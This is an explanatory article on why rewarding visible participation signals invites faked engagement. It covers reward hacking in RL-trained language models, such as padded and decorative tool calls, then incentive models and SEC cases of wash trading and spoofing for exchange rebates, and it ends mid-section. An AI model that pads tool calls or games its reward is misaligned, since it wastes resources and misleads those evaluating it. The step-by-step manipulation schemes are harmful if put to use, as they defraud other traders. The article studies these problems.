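# Rewarding AI agents for participation signals and the resulting incentives to fake engagement

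## What is a participation signal, and why is it rewarded?

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer chemistry questions using outside programs. In one version of the training, they rewarded the model for making the right calls to those programs and did not penalize extra calls. The model trained this way made about 18 calls per question, when about 3 would have been enough.

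A participation signal is a visible act that somebody counts as a contribution. One example is a tool call, which is a request that a model sends to a search engine, a program or a database. AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal, can also earn credit for posting a price on an exchange, filing a report or making a payment. The people who set such rewards usually want delivered value rather than the act itself. Delivered value is the benefit the reward is meant to produce, such as a correct answer or a market where other people can trade cheaply.

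Delivered value is often hard to measure, so designers reward something they can count. A reward computed from a measurable stand-in is called a proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who train language models depend on proxies because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness are hard to capture in a simple formula. A proxy can be useful without matching the true goal exactly, but it has to rank behaviours in the same order, and Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it does not. If a reward counts only how many of the necessary calls an attempt contains, an agent that makes the three right calls gets the same score as one that makes those three and fifteen more. An agent that is unsure which three are right does better by making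 all eighteen than by making its best guess, so the proxy gives the more wasteful behaviour the higher score.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high proxy reward without delivering the value it stands for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, defines it similarly, as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. Skalse and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, use a stricter definition that covers only cases where pursuing the proxy makes expected performance on the true goal worse. Under this definition, fifteen needless calls to a free calculator would not be reward hacking, but fifteen to a database that charges per query would be if the true goal includes limiting cost.

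When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, and it can take time to appear. Wang and colleagues describe an early stage of training in which a high proxy score tends to accompany real quality. Later, strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that the scoring method hardly covered, and a high score no longer indicates quality. A short trial can therefore miss flaws in a reward that appear with longer training.

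### How reinforcement learning strengthens a habit

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat what it did in its higher-scoring attempts. Dariani and colleagues had their model attempt each question five times, and a program scored every attempt against a reference list of calls. The training algorithm compared each score with the average of the five, then adjusted the model to make the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely. Training repeated this cycle a hundred times, on fresh batches of attempts.

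The algorithm credits each attempt as a whole. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question that needs three tool calls, and the reward ignores extra calls. Four attempts make three calls each and get two of the right ones, so they score 2/3. The fifth makes twelve calls, including all three right ones, and scores 1. The average is about 0.73, so the algorithm makes the fifth attempt more likely and the other four less likely. Because the score doesn't distinguish the fifth attempt's three useful calls from its nine useless ones, all twelve become more likely. After many rounds, the model calls tools in bulk, without anyone asking for this or the model needing to plan it.

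A similar habit can form when the reward doesn't depend on tool calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that the standard setup rewards only the final answer, so a needless call isn't penalized as long as the answer is right. If the successful attempts happened to include a web search, training reinforces the search along with everything else in them.

### What an exchange buys when it pays for quotes

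Exchanges also pay for participation, and what they hope to get in return can be seen in an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. The order book below takes its prices from a worked example in Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026), the terms of an exchange where people trade contracts that each pay one dollar if a future event happens.

| Waiting order | Price | Contracts |
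|---|---|---|
| Sell | 54 cents | 100 |
| Sell | 52 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 49 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 48 cents | 100 |

Every line is a limit order, an offer to trade at a stated price or better. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, 49 cents, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, 52 cents. The 3-cent difference is the spread. A buyer who wants 100 contracts right away sends a market order and gets them at 52 cents. This buyer is the taker, and the trader whose order was waiting is the maker. Makers can cancel their orders. If the maker at 52 cents cancels just before the buyer's order arrives, the buyer pays 54 cents per contract, or two dollars more for all 100.

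Liquidity is how easily people can trade immediately at low cost. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes the spread as a common indicator of it. In the example, someone who buys 100 contracts at 52 cents and immediately sells them again loses three dollars. A new maker who offers 100 contracts at 51 cents reduces that loss to two dollars. Liquidity also depends on the quantity on offer. A buyer of 200 contracts takes the first 100 at 52 cents and the rest at 54, so another 100 on offer at 52 would save that buyer two dollars. *Maker Rebates Program*, a help page for traders in fast crypto markets, lists tighter spreads, a smaller effect of each trade on the price, and more reliable fills as benefits of deeper liquidity for users.

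These savings are the delivered value and the posted order is only the signal, but ordinary usage blurs the two. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), for instance, uses "liquidity provision" to mean submitting limit orders. By that definition, an offer to sell at 99 cents in the book above provides liquidity, even though no sensible buyer would accept it.

Makers want something in return for waiting because, although they may get a better price than takers do, they may never trade at all. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for comments on exchange fees in 2018, one supporter of payments to makers, known as rebates, argued that people who post orders give up valuable options because they no longer choose when to trade and they show others what they intend. Another supporter argued that rebates draw more visible orders onto exchanges and so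 narrow spreads for investors. The SEC's *Transaction Fee Pilot for NMS Stocks* reports both arguments, along with strong objections, including that rebates tempt brokers to send customers' orders wherever the brokers earn most.

Exchanges make the payment in two main forms. With a maker rebate, the exchange pays the maker when a taker fills the waiting order. In 2018, seven of the thirteen US stock exchanges used this model and charged takers a fee. With a liquidity reward, the exchange pays for keeping qualifying orders on the book, whether or not anyone fills them. Gemini and Polymarket, another exchange for contracts on events, both pay liquidity rewards based on a snapshot of the book every minute. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes its formula as one that "rewards participation in markets".

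Two kinds of misconduct occur wherever exchanges make such payments. In a wash trade, the same party is in effect both buyer and seller. According to the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, a purchase and a sale appear to take place, but the trader takes no market risk. Spoofing is posting orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, and its purpose is usually to mislead other market participants, according to Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse*.

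### Why not pay for the value itself?

A designer may have good reason to reward a signal even knowing that it does not always indicate value, for example when the value arrives late or rarely. An option is a contract that gives the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Many options would pay off only after a very large price move, and few people trade these. A market maker who earns money only on completed trades could quote such an option all day and earn nothing. The quote is still useful on a day without trades, because holders can see the price at which they could sell. *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets* (2026) therefore models paying the maker a rebate for as long as its orders remain active. The rebate is larger for narrower spreads and can become a charge if the maker neglects the duty to quote.

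A language-model research agent may search, read and reason through many steps before it answers, and a reward for the answer alone gives it little information about which steps were worth taking. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists this sparse feedback among the problems of training on outcomes only. Its method gives most of the weight to rewards for intermediate steps at first, then gradually shifts it to a reward for the final answer.

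Value may also be produced by many participants and benefit many people. When one maker narrows the spread, every later trader gains, including those who have never dealt with that maker and will never pay for the service. Kalshi's *Volume Incentive Program* (2025), a filing from a third event-contract exchange, justifies rewarding trading volume by saying that more volume and liquidity benefit all participants. This argument is reasonable for liquidity, but for volume it assumes that the trades are between different people who each wanted to trade. It is also easier to count each participant's orders or messages than to work out which of ten makers persuaded a given customer to use the exchange, or which of ten agents supplied the step that made a joint answer correct.

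In a new market, traders avoid an empty order book, and makers have little reason to quote where nobody trades. Polymarket's first stated aim for its programme is to get liquidity going across all its markets. A payment for posting quotes can do this because makers can earn it before any takers arrive. A similar problem arises in training, where a model that has not learned how to call a tool cannot find out by trial that the tool helps. Dariani and colleagues observed that an untrained model was slow to pick up even the format of a tool call, so they had it imitate worked examples first. Designers can therefore sometimes get past the cold start without rewarding activity.

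These reasons don't determine which signal to reward. A filled order is closer to delivered value than a posted one, but only if another person chose to accept it.

### Padding, decoration and fabrication

Padding means performing more acts than are useful. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs in which two open-weight models worked through questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. In 83% of the runs, the model made at least one call that it could have dropped or merged with the call next to it, and 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Some of these were aimless searches or rechecks of confirmed results, and others repeated an earlier call almost exactly. These figures depend on judging after the fact what the answer needed. Rechecking a doubtful result may be sensible at the time even if it turns up nothing.

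Decoration is an act whose result the agent ignores, even though the number of calls may be reasonable. Ma and colleagues describe agents that search, receive documents, and then reason and answer as if they had never received them. They call this tool-call hacking. By their definition, it can be tested by changing the returned content in a way that should matter and checking whether the reasoning or the answer changes. They consider search tools more prone to it than calculators, because a program's output usually goes straight into the answer, where a mistake is easy to see.

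*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) gives weaker evidence that tool calls can be decorative. It compared agents that work with images and text against a reference model without tools. The agents made most of their tool calls on questions that the reference model answered correctly, and the paper likens much of the calling to "a learned reflex". The agents may still have used the results, perhaps to confirm answers they were unsure of.

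Fabrication means staging acts with oneself or with Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. On exchanges, it takes the form of wash trading. SEC (2021), a notice of charges against two traders, alleges that one of them, Suyun Gu, traded with himself about 11,400 times to collect maker rebates. Each of those trades produced a filled order, which is what the exchange pays for. Newer markets raise the same concern. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's summary by Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), reports that in August 2026 CFTC staff recommended that exchanges look for wash trading aimed at rebates and volume thresholds. Spoofing doesn't fit any of the three names exactly, because a spoofed order is a real offer while it stands, and someone fast enough can accept it.

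An agent can pad or decorate without any intent to deceive. In the twelve-call attempt described earlier, the algorithm strengthens everything that accompanied a good score, including the useless calls. Wang and colleagues treat reward hacking in general as a consequence of optimising a simplified score, but they also warn that capable models can reason about how others evaluate them, so a lack of intent shouldn't be assumed. Fabrication normally requires more arrangement, because someone has to open the second account or find the partner. Intent affects the remedy. The threat of a fine may stop a trader who washes trades on purpose, but a model that pads out of habit will continue until its training penalises the extra calls.

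## When does faking activity pay better than doing the work?

Suppose an act earns an agent a reward r. Doing it properly costs the agent c, and faking it costs k. With probability q the designer catches a fake, withholds the reward and charges a penalty F. An agent that does the work ends up with r − c, and an agent that fakes ends up, on average, with r(1 − q) − k − qF. Faking therefore pays better when

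r(1 − q) − k − qF > r − c, which simplifies to c − k > q(r + F).

The left side of the simplified version is what the agent saves by faking, and the right side is its expected loss from being caught.

Take a reward of r = 1, a cost of real work of c = 0.8 and a cost of faking of k = 0.05, so that faking saves 0.75. Without a penalty, a detected faker loses only the reward, so the designer has to catch more than 75% of fakes before honest work pays better. With a penalty of 4, a detected faker loses 5 in total, and catching more than 15% is enough. With a penalty of 74, catching more than 1% is enough. Holmström (1979) similarly noted in *Moral hazard and observability* that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did and high penalties are possible, the designer needs to check only rarely. When an act costs almost nothing to fake, as in rebate schemes where traders can fill their own orders,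 faking saves nearly the whole cost of the real work.

A high penalty may not deter faking, because an agent can't pay more than it has, and one that can abandon a free account and open another may lose only its deposit. Checks also make mistakes. If the designer wrongly treats a share p of honest acts as fakes, the condition for faking becomes c − k > (q − p)(r + F), so deterrence depends on how much more often the check flags fakes than honest acts. With a penalty of 4 and a check that flags 20% of fakes and 10% of honest acts, the honest agent loses an average of 0.3 per act and the faker loses 0.05, so either would do better by doing nothing.

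### Why a larger reward is a poor remedy

If the designer never detects fakes, faking pays better whenever it costs less than the work (k < c), regardless of the size of the reward. If the designer detects some fakes, a larger reward gives the faker more to lose, but it is an expensive deterrent. With a 10% detection rate and no penalty, the reward for work that costs 0.8 would have to exceed 7.5 to deter faking. A reward of 1 with a penalty of 6.5 reaches the same threshold, and honest agents never pay the penalty if the checks are accurate.

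A larger reward also attracts agents that can't do the real work. Such an agent chooses between faking and doing nothing, and it fakes when r(1 − q) is greater than k + qF. With the penalty fixed at 4, the table shows what share of fakes the designer has to catch to deter each kind of agent.

| Reward | To deter an agent that can do the work for 0.8 | To deter an agent that cannot do the work |
|---|---|---|
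| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 49.4% |

The arithmetic changes for a language model in training, because effort doesn't lower its reward unless the reward accounts for it. The drawback of honest work is then that it may fail. Suppose honest attempts succeed one time in five, and fakes earn the reward r unless they are caught, which happens with probability q. Without a penalty for being caught, honest attempts average 0.2r and fakes average (1 − q)r, so the designer has to catch more than 80% of fakes whatever the reward is. With a fixed penalty, raising the reward makes the problem worse. If the penalty is 4 and the detection rate is 16%, both strategies average 0.2 when the reward is 1, but when it is 2, honest attempts average 0.4 and fakes average 1.04.

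### Paid work crowds out unpaid work

An agent can also neglect valuable work without faking anything. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled agents who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would stop promoting curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests measure.

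In the model, if the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for the measured task equals the value of a little more effort on it, minus the value of the other effort it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth 1 and takes 0.6 hours away from class discussion. If discussion is also worth 1 per hour, the best bonus is 0.4. If discussion is worth 2 per hour, the formula gives −0.2, which means the school would rather discourage test practice. But teachers can easily lower scores on purpose, and a negative bonus would reward them for it, so the best the school can do is pay no bonus. If practising one skill makes the other easier to teach, the best bonus is higher than the value of the measured task alone.

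Holmström and Milgrom also considered a more extreme case, in which a building contractor divides hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care, which the homeowner can't. The job is worth nothing without some care. The contractor finds both kinds of work equally hard and, for a fixed fee, will work a certain number of hours and split them as the homeowner prefers. With any bonus for speed, the contractor would put all the hours into speed and the job would be worthless, so the fixed fee is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk. An AI agent with a fixed computing budget and a reward for each report it files faces a similar choice, because every extra report uses time it could have spent checking the others.

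The argument assumes that the agent will do some work without extra reward. A person may do so out of interest or pride. If a designer stops rewarding an act during training, the model will do it only if other rewards or its existing habits lead it to. If the model has never learned to check its sources, removing the reward for reports won't teach it to.

Another option is to divide the tasks between workers. In the model, one worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and another should take the rest, with weaker bonuses. Holmström and Milgrom caution that this isn't always possible, because a worker who produces goods quickly can usually save time by taking less care over the same goods.

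### How much value can a distorted measure buy?

Some effort raises the measure but delivers nothing of value. Holmström calls this manipulation in his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, and credits the economist George Baker with the analysis. A version of that analysis with simple effort costs shows how much value the designer loses.

Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the agent's effort on two activities, such as useful tool calls and padding. Each unit of effort on activity i produces value fᵢ and adds gᵢ to the measure. Total value is therefore f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure totals g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each further unit of effort on an activity costs more than the one before. The designer pays a bonus b for each unit of the measure.

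The agent chooses its effort to maximise b(g·a) − |a|²/2, and the solution is a = bg. It divides its effort in proportion to what each activity adds to the measure, and f plays no part in the choice. The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of the effort. The bonus only moves money from designer to agent, so it cancels out, which leaves

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

This is largest when b = f·g/|g|², and it then equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the designer could pay for value directly, the agent would choose a = f, and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

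share of the ideal surplus = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. If both point in the same direction, the designer gets the whole ideal surplus. If they are at right angles, the designer gets nothing.

Suppose useful calls take thought, so a unit of effort spent on them adds only 0.2 to the count, while a unit spent on padding adds 1. Only the useful calls have value. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (0.2, 1), and the best bonus is 0.2/1.04, or about 0.19. The agent puts 0.04 units of effort into useful calls and 0.19 into padding. The surplus is about 0.019, under 4% of the ideal 0.5. If a designer responded to the lack of useful work by raising the bonus to 1, useful effort would rise to 0.2, but padding would rise to 1, and the agent would spend effort costing 0.52 to produce value of 0.2. Any bonus above about 0.38 is worse than no bonus.

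The next table keeps f = (1, 0) and varies the measure.

| Added to the measure by useful effort and by padding | Best bonus | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.19 | 4% |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying every score by ten would change the best bonus but not the share, because the angle would stay the same. The calculation also assumes that padding wastes effort without making useful work harder. If padding and useful work compete for the same hours, as in the contractor's case, the loss can be greater.

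Holmström's real-world example is the US bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts raised the managers' measured performance and earned them bonuses, but brought the bank only about $2.6 million in profit. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation a far larger cost.

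### When is a proxy hackable?

The squared cosine measures how much value a proxy loses. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any change in behaviour could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. It compares policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation and may include some randomness. A proxy is hackable relative to a set of policies if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. A pair doesn't count if either reward scores the two policies equally.

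In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if every policy is a fixed choice of rooms, because ignoring the kitchen can create or break ties but never reverses a ranking.

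That second proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin and clean the attic on heads, and another is always to clean the kitchen. The proxy gives the first an expected score of 0.5 and the second 0, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes all policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. An expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each act in each situation, so with any other proxy, some small change in the agent's behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

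A designer can't avoid this by considering only good policies, even though training should eliminate the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues showed that it doesn't help to restrict the set to policies with close to the best possible score, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. Both sets still contain all the small adjustments around some policy, which are enough for the proof.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of distinct policies changes the result. Every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't reproduce the true ranking. But the proxy a designer has already chosen may still be hackable. The proxy that rewarded only the attic was hackable even with just eight fixed choices of rooms. Capping an agent at five tool calls per question also restricts its options, and it limits how many calls the agent can waste. But if the reward counts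 calls, the agent can still score higher with five useless calls than with three useful ones.

Hackability is also a poor guide to how much damage to expect. In the table above, the measure that gives 1 for useful effort and 0.2 for padding is hackable, because an agent that cut its useful effort by 0.1 and added 0.6 of padding would raise the measure by 0.02 and lower the value by 0.1. The measure still achieves 96% of the ideal surplus, and at the best bonus the agent has no reason to make this change, because the extra padding costs more than it earns. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also counts pairs of policies in which the one with the lower proxy score is excellent but so complex that training would hardly ever find it. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small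 losses of true reward, or take into account which policies training is likely to reach.

### When it makes sense to pay for activity

Rewarding activity can still make sense when the record of it is poor. In a 1979 paper, Holmström considered an employer who sees the result of an agent's work and could also base pay on another signal. He proved that the signal can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the result doesn't. This is called the informativeness principle. For example, if a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions beyond the fact that a burglary happened. The insurer should therefore make the homeowner pay a fixed amount, whatever the size of the loss.

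Rewarding participation signals can be worthwhile where results are rare. For a rarely traded option, a day without trades reveals little about whether the market maker was at work. Suppose the exchange's unreliable record shows a quote on 60% of days when the maker is diligent and on 50% of days when it isn't. A bonus of 0.1 for each recorded quote then earns a diligent maker 0.01 more per day on average. The bonus also makes the maker's income less predictable, so a cautious maker needs extra pay to accept the risk. But halving the bonus halves the incentive and cuts that extra pay to roughly a quarter. If the bonus is small enough, the incentive is therefore worth more than the extra pay, and the exchange can rely a little less on other, riskier forms of pay.

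The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and that the contract can take any form. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the employer can use only simple contracts, such as a fixed rate per unit. His method also relies on examining small changes in effort, but a switch from working to faking can be a large change. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for a signal to be valuable that accounts for larger changes.

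For participation signals, the most important assumption is that the agent chooses only how hard to work, and that this choice affects both the result and the signal. The maker in the example can get more quotes recorded only by being more diligent. If it can also post quotes at prices nobody would accept, it can raise the signal without improving the market, and the calculation with f and g applies instead.

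Past data may not reveal this danger. Before the exchange pays for quotes, nobody has a reason to post useless ones, so the number of quotes may track market quality almost perfectly. The exchange could reasonably overestimate how good a measure quotes will be once it pays for them, because the angle between f and g depends on everything a maker could do, including things no maker has yet had a reason to try.

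## How have traders collected rewards without supplying liquidity?

Traders earn no maker rebates for posting orders that nobody will accept. In early 2021, Suyun Gu, the wash trader mentioned earlier, and his friend Yong Lee collected rebates by filling their own orders.

### Gu and Lee's trades with themselves

The scheme relied on a difference between brokers, according to the SEC's complaint (2021). Some brokers pass an exchange's rebates and fees on to their customers. Others send customers' orders to a wholesaler, a large trading firm that either trades against an order itself or forwards it to an exchange. If the wholesaler forwards the order, it pays the exchange's fee and the customer usually pays nothing. Gu and Lee therefore posted their maker orders through a broker that passed on rebates and filled them through one that didn't pass on fees.

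They traded put options, which give the right to sell shares at a set price. On 4 March 2021, for example, Gu traded puts to sell shares in Rocket Companies for $5. The shares closed at $26.86 that day. Rocket was one of the "meme stocks" that people were promoting on social media, and Gu expected few others to want to bet on its collapse. A stranger was therefore unlikely to fill his waiting order before he did. The wholesaler was also unlikely to want the contracts for itself, so it would forward his other order to the exchange.

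The round trip took 35 seconds:

1. At 13:07:54, Gu offered 500 contracts for sale through the broker that passed on rebates.
2. At 13:08:02, he sent an order to buy 500 contracts through the other broker. The two orders filled each other a second later, and he earned a rebate of $215.
3. At 13:08:11, he posted an order in the rebate account to buy the 500 contracts back.
4. At 13:08:22 and 13:08:28, he sold 100 and then 400 contracts from the other account. These trades earned him $43 and $172.

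Gu finished with the same holdings he started with, plus $430 in rebates. The price of the options didn't matter, because any loss in one account was a gain in the other.

The exchange charged takers 50 cents per contract. At its highest volume tier, it paid makers' brokers 53 cents, adding 3 cents of its own money to attract orders. Gu's broker kept 10 of the 53 cents and passed on 43. At those rates, the payments on the 1,000 contracts in the example were as follows, before commissions.

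| Party | Received | Paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu | $430 | $0 | +$430 |
| Broker that passed on rebates | $530 | $430 | +$100 |
| Exchange | $500 | $530 | −$30 |
| Wholesaler | $0 | $500 | −$500 |

The exchange funded the programme, but the wholesaler bore most of the cost.

Gu was responsible for most of the trading. The complaint gives these approximate trade and contract counts, with the dollar amounts as minimums.

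| | Gu | Lee | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trades | 11,430 | 2,360 | 13,790 |
| Option contracts | 2.9 million | 405,000 | 3.3 million |
| Rebates received | $1,370,000 | $174,000 | $1,544,000 |
| Gain after commissions and fees | $668,671 | $51,334 | $720,005 |

The SEC's summary figure of "over $1 million" refers to the two men's combined rebates before costs. Commissions and fees took about half of Gu's rebates and 70% of Lee's, leaving Gu about 23 cents per contract and Lee about 13. Faking could be worthwhile despite these costs because neither man was doing any of the work of a real market maker.

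The SEC alleged that the trades also misled other people by distorting the recorded volume in some options and inducing other traders to trade contracts that otherwise had little activity. High volume normally suggests that a buyer will be able to find someone to sell to later. A person who bought Rocket puts because 1,000 contracts had just changed hands might have found that the only active trader was Gu, who wanted to trade with himself. In such a case, the rebate, which was meant to make trading easier, would have paid for trades that made the options look easier to trade than they were.

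Both brokers froze the men's accounts on 4 March, two weeks after Gu began. Lee stopped, but Gu opened an account at another broker and borrowed accounts from a relative and friends. He also rented remote servers so that the accounts would appear to belong to people at different computers. He traded this way from 25 March until mid-April, adding roughly $178,000 to his net gain. When one of the new brokers asked about his strategy, he said he aimed to open and close trades at the same price and profit from the rebates, which was accurate but omitted that he was on both sides of the trades.

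Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to give up his $51,334 gain and pay $515 in interest and a $25,000 penalty. Gu fought the case and lost in September 2024, when the judge ruled for the SEC without a trial because no material facts were in dispute (Perera, 2024, *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees*). The court later ordered him to pay $1.3 million, made up of $621,000 in profits, an equal penalty and interest (Investment Executive, *Market manipulation*). A penalty equal to the profit is modest by the faking threshold in the previous section. If a trader weighs only the money, it deters him only when he thinks he has at least an even chance of getting caught.

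### Hidden orders on the PHLX exchange

Between May 2011 and December 2012, Behruz Afshar, his twin brother Shahryar and their friend Richard Kenny collected rebates on PHLX, a US options exchange, by luring other traders into filling hidden orders, according to the SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2016). The three men consented to the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

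The hidden orders were "all-or-none" orders, which trade in full or not at all. PHLX didn't display them, but it treated them as maker orders and paid a rebate when somebody filled them. The table shows one of Kenny's trades on 15 October 2012, in options to buy Ford shares. At the start, the lowest visible offer to sell was 9 cents.

| Time | Event | Highest visible bid |
|---|---|---|
| 9:52:50 to 9:52:54 | Kenny posts twelve hidden orders, each to sell ten contracts at 8 cents | 7 cents |
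| 9:52:56 | He posts a visible order to buy one contract at 8 cents, and cancels it after three seconds | 8 cents, then 7 |
| 9:56:01 | He posts another visible order to buy one contract at 8 cents | 8 cents |
| 9:56:03 | He adds six hidden sell orders, for a total of 180 contracts | 8 cents |
| By 9:56:43 | Other traders bid 8 cents and fill all eighteen hidden orders | 8 cents |
| 9:56:45 | Kenny cancels his one-contract order | 7 cents |

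The one-contract order was the spoof. It couldn't fill any of the hidden orders, because each required a buyer for ten contracts. But it raised the highest visible bid by a cent, and other traders raised their bids to match it. Kenny's side earned 26 cents for each of the 180 contracts, or $46.80.

Automated traders were vulnerable to this. On 31 October, Kenny placed hidden orders to sell 240 General Electric options at 7 cents and a visible order to buy one. About five minutes later, a market-making firm's algorithm joined the visible order with a bid for 130 contracts, to provide liquidity at the new price and perhaps earn a rebate. Instead, the bid immediately filled thirteen of the hidden orders, and PHLX charged the firm a taker fee. The firm's head trader worked out what might have happened and wrote to the exchange the same day.

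Kenny arguably did supply liquidity, since his hidden offers were real and, at 8 cents, cheaper than the visible offer of 9 cents. A buyer who actually wanted Ford options got a good price. But many of the people who filled such orders were hoping to be makers themselves, and they raised their bids only because they mistook the one-contract order for genuine demand. They paid a cent more than the previous bid, plus a fee.

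The Afshars and Kenny also took a risk that Gu avoided. After selling the 180 contracts, they had to buy them back, typically by running the same trick in the other direction. An option contract covers 100 shares, so a one-cent rise in the price before they closed the position would have cost them $180, nearly four times the rebate. However, Behruz had learned that PHLX charged no cancellation fee on all-or-none orders from accounts marked "customer", so they paid nothing when a hidden order attracted nobody and they cancelled it.

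The scheme ended in January 2013, when PHLX stopped using maker-taker pricing for customer orders. Behruz wrote, "Bye bye AON fun," where AON means all-or-none. The scheme had brought in over $204,000 in rebates, though the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) originally alleged over $225,000.

The larger figure of over $2 million in the same case comes from a separate scheme, in which the men mislabelled their orders to avoid fees. To help ordinary investors, several options exchanges gave "customer" orders lower fees and priority over "professional" orders at the same price. Anyone who averaged more than 390 orders a day in any month, about one for each minute of trading, became a professional for the following quarter. The Afshars switched their trading between their two companies, Fineline and Makino, each quarter. In October 2011, Fineline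 placed 91,250 orders and Makino placed 78. In January 2012, after Fineline had become a professional, it placed 438 orders and Makino placed 97,122.

The rule required brokers to add up all accounts with the same owner. The men told their broker that each brother was the sole owner of one company, although Behruz had a stake in both. They used these Sybil identities to make their activity look smaller than it was, because a low count earned the reward. This also helped the spoofing, because they always had an account from which they could cancel hidden orders for free.

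The SEC ordered the three to give up about $1.57 million and pay $325,000 in penalties. It also barred Behruz and Kenny from the securities industry, with a right to reapply. These sanctions covered both schemes, so they don't show what sanctions the spoofing alone would have brought.

### Tokens for trading volume

Some cryptocurrency exchanges have rewarded trading with cryptocurrency they issue themselves. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) compared four exchanges for NFTs (unique digital items such as artworks). It looked for wash trading by searching for groups of accounts that passed items around in circles. Wash trades made up 94.5% of volume on LooksRare and 84.2% on X2Y2, which both rewarded trading, but were minimal on OpenSea and Blur.

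Fake trades can come to dominate a market that rewards trading volume. Suppose an exchange gives out tokens worth $1,000 a day, in proportion to each user's trading, and charges a 2% fee on every trade. Genuine customers trade $10,000 a day. If total daily volume is V dollars, each dollar of trading earns 1,000/V dollars in tokens and costs 2 cents in fees. Wash trading is profitable while 1,000/V is more than 0.02, or until V reaches $50,000. If enough wash traders compete for the tokens, they will add $40,000 of fake volume, or 80% of the total.

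In general, this model gives

fake share of volume = 1 − (fees paid by genuine customers ÷ value of the tokens).

In the example, genuine customers pay $200 in fees and the tokens are worth $1,000. Doubling the reward without attracting more genuine trading would raise the fake share to 90%. The share would reach 94.5% if the tokens were worth about 18 times the genuine fees. The model assumes that the exchange never catches fake traders. An exchange might not try very hard to catch them, because at the break-even point it collects as much in fees as it gives away in tokens.

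Comparing four exchanges can't prove that the rewards caused the difference, because the exchanges may have differed in other ways. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* describes the rewards only as a potential catalyst, but the pattern matches what the calculation predicts. The study also argues that such rewards attract users and volume in the short term but can undermine themselves, because wash traders dilute the rewards for everyone else and the token's price may fall as users leave.

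### How much of Polymarket's volume was fake?

The link between reward and trading is less certain on Polymarket. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, November 2025, revised January 2026) analysed the exchange's complete trading history from November 2022 to October 2025.

Polymarket's records show which wallet, or cryptocurrency account, made each trade, but not who owns the wallet, and one person can open thousands. Trading quickly in and out doesn't prove wash trading, because honest market makers do the same. To tell the two apart, Sirolly and colleagues looked at whom each wallet traded with. They first scored every wallet on how consistently it closed its positions instead of holding them until the event was decided. They then repeatedly replaced each wallet's score with a weighted average of its initial score and its trading partners' current scores,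 until the scores settled. They classified trades between two wallets with high enough final scores as likely wash trades.

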